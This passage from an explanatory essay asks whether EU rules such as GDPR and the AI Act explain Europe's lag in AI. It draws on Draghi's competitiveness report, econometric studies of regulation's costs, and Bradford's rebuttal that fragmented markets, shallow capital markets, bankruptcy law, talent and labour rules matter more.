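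Congress was still considering its own rules in the autumn of 2026. According to The Next Web's October article *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill*, a draft bill that Anthropic circulated there would override some state laws and let the government block a model only if it convinced a court of an imminent catastrophic risk. Even this company's proposal would give Washington a power over models that it lacks today, though a narrower one than the Commission has. Washington also regulates AI by controlling exports of advanced chips, which matters a great deal to the companies that make and buy them.

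"Europe regulates" is true, and Europe regulates more than America does. Whether it regulates more than China depends on the measure. The AI Act covers many more uses, such as hiring and lending, and allows larger fines, while China has tighter control over what a chatbot may say and whether it may launch. The saying leaves out China's regulation.

### Europe's own innovators

*Europe's Innovators Are Waking Up* (Merli, 2025), the IMF magazine article that calls the AI Act "Exhibit A", mostly defends European innovation. It quotes the saying to object that reality is "more nuanced". Merli lists the Swedish music service Spotify, the Swedish payments company Klarna, the German software company SAP, and Feedzai, a Portuguese company that uses AI to detect fraud in $6 trillion of payments a year. His best examples are in medicine. Denmark's Novo Nordisk makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, and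 Germany's BioNTech developed a COVID-19 vaccine with the American company Pfizer.

These companies show that Europe does more than regulate, but few of them build AI. Merli also cites research on the 20 companies whose patent applications most often cite work funded by the European Research Council. More than half are American. Europe's public money thus funds discoveries that American companies are often better at turning into products. Draghi said in Milan that European institutions publish about as much research as American ones, and that Europe files about a fifth of the world's international patent applications, slightly more than North America.

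France's Mistral is the exception in AI. In October 2026 it released the weights of Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters, as The Next Web reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*. Europe therefore does build large models, but the open-weight leaders in Raschka's comparison are Chinese and American.

The Dutch company ASML is a much better answer to the joke. It has a near-monopoly on extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC relies on these machines to make almost every leading AI chip, so American and Chinese AI companies both depend on a European invention. China's difficulty in obtaining the machines is one of the main limits on its chip industry. Yet the patent study doesn't list ASML among the EU's ten leading semiconductor innovators, because much of the company's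 progress comes from small improvements to mature methods. The study therefore probably undercounts the kind of innovation Europe is best at.

Europe's successes in AI patents are more modest. Ericsson, whose executives complain about European rules, has overtaken Nokia among the EU's leading sources of radical novelties. The EU also comes close to China in the small field of AI ethics and explainable models, where it produced 18 percent of the three economies' breakthroughs and China produced 20 percent. Bruegel notes that some of these inventions, which reduce bias, fit well with GDPR, the EU's data protection law.

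How inventive Europe looks also depends on which countries are counted. Draghi and the patent researchers use "Europe" to mean the EU. Stanford HAI counts two European models for 2025, but one is British, so the EU has one. Merli counts three British companies, the bank Revolut, the drug company AstraZeneca and the chip designer ARM, and two Swiss ones, Roche and Novartis. Neither Britain nor Switzerland is in the EU. A defender of EU regulation therefore can't cite ARM as proof that companies thrive under the AI Act, and a critic who mocks Europe for having no AI industry has to decide whether to count Google DeepMind's London laboratory.

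## Does regulation explain Europe's lag, and what do its defenders answer?

In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on Europe's competitiveness for the European Commission. He counted about 100 EU laws on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks, and cited a survey in which over 60 percent of EU companies called regulation an obstacle to investment. He criticised the AI Act for putting extra duties on general-purpose models above a computing power threshold that some leading models already exceeded. He also complained that limits on storing and processing data make it harder to assemble large datasets for training AI.

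Draghi blamed Europe's lag on regulation, but also on a divided market, low investment, expensive energy and a failure to turn research into products. His survey figure shows that managers find rules a nuisance, as they probably do in every country, but it doesn't show how much less they invest because of them. Economists have produced better evidence by comparing what companies and investors did with and without a particular rule.

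### Measuring the cost of rules

GDPR's effect on investment was easier to study because the law began to apply across the EU on a single day, 25 May 2018. In *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (2021), Jian Jia, Ginger Zhe Jin and Liad Wagman compared venture capital deals in the EU with deals in the United States and the rest of the world from January 2014 to April 2019. Comparing regions removes the effect of anything that influenced investors everywhere. After GDPR began to apply, EU start-ups closed 26.1 percent fewer deals a month relative to American ones, according to INFORMS (2021), the paper's publisher. The fall was larger, about 31 percent, for start-ups that relied more on data, which suggests that GDPR was at least partly responsible.

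The data cover less than a year of GDPR, and the effect was larger in the first six months than in the next six, so some investors may have been waiting to see how the authorities would enforce the law. Faster growth in American deals could explain part of the relative fall, but probably not all of it, because the comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results.

A follow-up by Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025), *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?*, adds a comparison between industries that depend heavily on personal data and industries that don't. This controls for anything that affected all European industries equally, such as a weak economy. In the data-heavy European industries, financing rounds with American investors and no EU ones fell by 19.2 percent relative to the others. So GDPR seems to have cost Europe some of the foreign capital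 it badly needs.

The most dramatic figures concern apps. In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022) followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They conclude that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps, and found that the number of new apps halved in the quarters after it began to apply. Using a model of supply and demand, they estimate that the law reduces app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third each in the long run. Apps also became less intrusive, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, a summary by the NBER, the American research organisation that issued the study.

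Kollnig and Binns (2022), two Oxford computer scientists, objected in *Response* that the study had no control group and left out a key variable. They think it probably overestimates how many apps GDPR drove out, and that other changes may explain the losses better. The investment studies have a stronger design because they compare Europe with somewhere else. American developers also have to follow GDPR when they serve Europeans, so even a real loss of apps wouldn't show that Europe fell behind America.

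Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2021), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour rules, many of which start to apply when a company reaches 50 employees. A company with 49 employees therefore has a reason not to grow, and so less reason to innovate. The economists found that the share of companies that innovate drops sharply just below the threshold. When demand for their products rose, companies just below it responded with less innovation than others. Using a model fitted to these data, the economists estimate that the rules reduce innovation across the French economy by about 5.4 percent.

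This is convincing evidence that rules can discourage invention, because companies just above and below 50 employees are otherwise much alike. The national figure is less certain because it depends on the model. The economists also found that the loss was limited to incremental inventions, but the saying is mostly about breakthroughs.

None of these effects is large enough to explain Europe's lag in AI. According to Greg Ip's column, European AI companies raised a quarter as much venture capital as American ones. Even if GDPR had permanently cut European funding by 26 percent, which the study of deals cannot show, undoing that cut would bring European funding to only about a third of the American total.

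### Bradford's other causes

The main rebuttal comes from Anu Bradford, the Columbia University law professor who named the Brussels effect. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) accepts that Europe is far behind and that GDPR is costly, especially for small companies. But she doubts the app study because many apps are copies, and having more of them doesn't always mean more innovation. She argues that four other causes explain most of the gap. A shorter version in the online magazine ProMarket adds rigid labour markets as a fifth.

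Europe's market is fragmented. An American start-up can grow across a huge country before it has to deal with a foreign language or legal system. The EU has 24 official languages, and its members have different rules on sales tax, copyright and software warranties. Patrick Borre, a co-founder of the ticketing company Billetto, says a start-up in Denmark has a home market half the size of London. In 2015 only 4 percent of the digital services that people used in the EU came from another member state.

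Bradford defends EU laws by arguing that without GDPR or the AI Act, companies would face 27 national laws rather than no regulation. This is a strong point, but a shared law helps less if each country enforces it differently. Jia told INFORMS that uncertainty about how national authorities would enforce GDPR may have put off some investors.

Europe's capital markets are shallow, so its start-ups can often raise their first money at home but struggle to find the large sums they need later. American venture capital funds get much of their money from pension funds and universities. Pension funds became important after the United States relaxed its rules on their investments in the late 1970s, which by some estimates increased the money in venture capital funds tenfold by the early 1980s. European pension funds still face tight restrictions on such investments. The American government has also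 spent heavily on technology. Its defence research agency, DARPA, financed the forerunner of the internet and the AI project that led to Apple's Siri.

**Harsh bankruptcy law.** Founders often put their own money into a company before investors will, so they can go bankrupt themselves if it fails. American law generally frees them from their debts sooner than European law does and lets them keep more of their property. Bradford cites a study of the United States and ten European jurisdictions that found that harsh personal bankruptcy laws discourage people from starting risky companies. She also thinks Europeans attach more shame to failure.

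Bankruptcy law is probably the weakest of Bradford's explanations. In the OECD ranking she cites, the personal cost of failure is lowest in the United States, Canada and Turkey. It is among the highest in Sweden, which nevertheless produced Spotify and Klarna. Bradford herself mentions studies that found no benefit from lenient bankruptcy law.

**Europe attracts less foreign talent.** Immigrants founded or co-founded 55 percent of America's billion-dollar start-ups, according to a 2018 study. Bradford has no directly comparable figure for Europe, but she cites research showing that 60 percent of leading AI researchers work at American institutions and 11 percent at European ones. Over half of those in America are immigrants or foreign nationals. The EU has no single visa that lets skilled foreigners work in all its member states. It also loses its own people. Ali Ghodsi left Sweden in 2009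 for what he thought would be a year at Berkeley, then helped found the data company Databricks in San Francisco.

**Rigid labour markets.** When generative AI took off, American companies quickly dropped other projects and laid off thousands of workers. European companies find this harder, and Bradford thinks they are more cautious about pay and stock options as a result. The French study, which measured the cost of labour rules, supports her. But she also gives the example of California, which refuses to enforce clauses that stop employees from joining a competitor, so people and ideas move freely between its companies. This counts against her argument, because it is also a labour rule and restricts what employers can put in a contract.

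Much of Bradford's list is regulation, including limits on pension funds, bankruptcy codes, visa rules, taxes on stock options and protection against dismissal. The founder in Ip's column who complained about stock options and dismissal rules could cite her in support. She therefore concedes a lot to anyone who uses "Europe regulates" to mean that European law in general makes it hard to build a company, but much less to people who use it to mock GDPR or the AI Act, because she doesn't blame those laws. Most of her remedies would also require new European laws, such as common rules for capital markets and bankruptcy.

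Her argument has limits even against the narrower claim, because she admits that the weight of each cause is hard to measure and so can't show that digital rules contribute little. Her causes also partly overlap with those rules, as GDPR seems to have reduced American investment in Europe. She points out that American giants kept innovating despite EU fines and privacy rules, but their experience is weak evidence about start-ups with no legal department. Tal Zarsky, one of the scholars she argues against, reviewed her article for the online law journal Jotwell in March 2025. He praised it, but thinks that her points can be countered and that research on GDPR's effect on innovation is still inconclusive.

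### The timing argument

GDPR also came too late to explain why Europe didn't produce Amazon, Google or Facebook. As Budd points out, all three were at least 14 years old when it began to apply. Bradford goes further and argues that Europe hardly regulated the digital economy before 2010, when the Commission opened its first antitrust investigation into Google. A European law passed in 2000 even protected online platforms from liability for their users' posts, much as American law did.

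| Date | Technology | EU rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Amazon founded | |
| 1995 | | Data Protection Directive |
| 1998 | Google founded | |
| 2000 | | e-Commerce Directive |
| 2004 | Facebook founded | |
| May 2018 | | GDPR applies |
| April 2021 | | Commission proposes the AI Act |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT | |
| August 2024 | | AI Act enters into force |
| February 2025 | | Bans on "unacceptable" uses apply |
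| August 2025 | | Duties for makers of general-purpose models apply |
| August 2026 | | Commission can fine those makers |

The argument works against blaming GDPR for the lag, but the EU had a privacy law, the 1995 directive, before Google existed. Bradford considers that directive weaker than GDPR. Still, Zarsky and another legal scholar, Anupam Chander, have argued that strict privacy law held back European internet companies while America's looser rules helped their rivals.

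The timing gives even less reason to blame the AI Act. OpenAI released ChatGPT 20 months before the Act entered into force and almost three years before makers of general-purpose models had any duties under it. Three months before that release, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) noted in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* that the draft didn't treat such models as high-risk, although lawmakers might still add rules for them. A European company that wanted to build a chatbot then therefore had little to fear from the draft.

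GDPR came too late to have prevented a European Google, but it could have made a company like OpenAI less likely to emerge in Europe, because it had applied for four and a half years when ChatGPT appeared. Companies train language models on enormous amounts of text, much of which contains personal data. Bradford herself cites a survey suggesting that GDPR makes it more expensive for AI start-ups to collect and analyse data, and Zarsky expects EU privacy law to have a significant effect on European AI.

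Rules can also affect investors before they apply. After the EU adopted GDPR in 2016, deals for consumer start-ups fell significantly, even though the law would not apply for another two years. The overall effect in those two years was much smaller than the effect after May 2018, when the law began to apply, but it wasn't zero. Investors may have reacted to the AI Act in the same way from 2021 on. This would be hard to measure, because money poured into American AI companies after ChatGPT for reasons unrelated to EU rules. The timing argument will also become less useful over time, because it doesn't cover companies that start now, with many of the Act's duties already in force.

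### Rights, safety and the Brussels effect

Some defenders of regulation say Europe should not be judged by its technology companies at all. The January 2026 column in Ara admits that the EU sometimes seems eager to look ridiculous, as with a proposal to allow 9.7 days of fishing a year. But it argues that Europe owes its prosperity to regulated markets, and that without rules a minority gets rich while everyone else suffers from pollution, expensive housing and inequality. It cites the French economist Gabriel Zucman, who says that Europeans have more free time, better healthcare, more equality and lower emissions than Americans, with similar productivity.

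Draghi disagrees about productivity, attributing about 70 percent of the gap in income per person between the EU and the United States to the EU's lower productivity. Zucman's claim is roughly right for Europe's richest countries, but not for the EU as a whole. The other benefits are real, but they come more from public spending and labour law than from digital rules, so they are a better defence of the European welfare state than of the AI Act.

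Eguiluz, Laukyte and colleagues (2025), in *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights*, defend the Act directly. They argue that governments have to regulate a technology early, because it is very hard to change once people depend on it. They also think rules help an industry by making people trust it, and they use aviation as an example. In 1959 an air passenger in the United States or Canada had a 1 in 25,000 chance of a fatal crash on each departure. The risk in the United States and the EU is now about 1 in 29 million, and they credit the drop largely to stricter safety rules. They answer complaints about cost by pointing to the Act's "sandboxes", in which companies can test AI under a regulator's supervision. Companies that follow the agreed plan in good faith don't risk fines under the Act.

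Aviation is a good example because America regulated aircraft strictly and remained a leader in building them, though better engineering must also have made flying safer. The authors are less persuasive when they define innovation as *responsible* innovation. On that definition, a product that violates people's rights doesn't count as innovation, so rules against it can't reduce innovation. This does little to answer a critic who is worried about how many AI companies Europe has.

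Defenders also have a more practical argument, based on the Brussels effect. According to Bradford, Meta, Google, Apple and Microsoft have made GDPR their worldwide privacy standard. If EU rules spread widely enough, American and Chinese companies bear similar costs to European ones, and the rules no longer put Europe at much of a disadvantage.

In 2022 Siegmann and Anderljung thought that foreign governments and companies were likely to adopt parts of the AI Act. They expected companies to apply the rules abroad for products such as medical devices and some worker-management software, but thought this less likely for credit scoring, which varies more by region. They also warned that a company can leave the EU market or make a separate version for it if that costs less. Apple's plan to withhold AI features from European iPhones in 2024 was a limited example, involving one company and one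 set of features.

Critics reply that none of this gives Europe an AI industry. Robert Habeck, a former German economy minister, remarked that the best regulation is worth little without European companies. The Brussels effect depends on a market too valuable for foreign companies to leave, and Europe's market will matter less to them if its economy keeps falling behind. Draghi similarly warns that unless Europe becomes more productive, it won't be able to pay for the social model that defenders of regulation want to protect.
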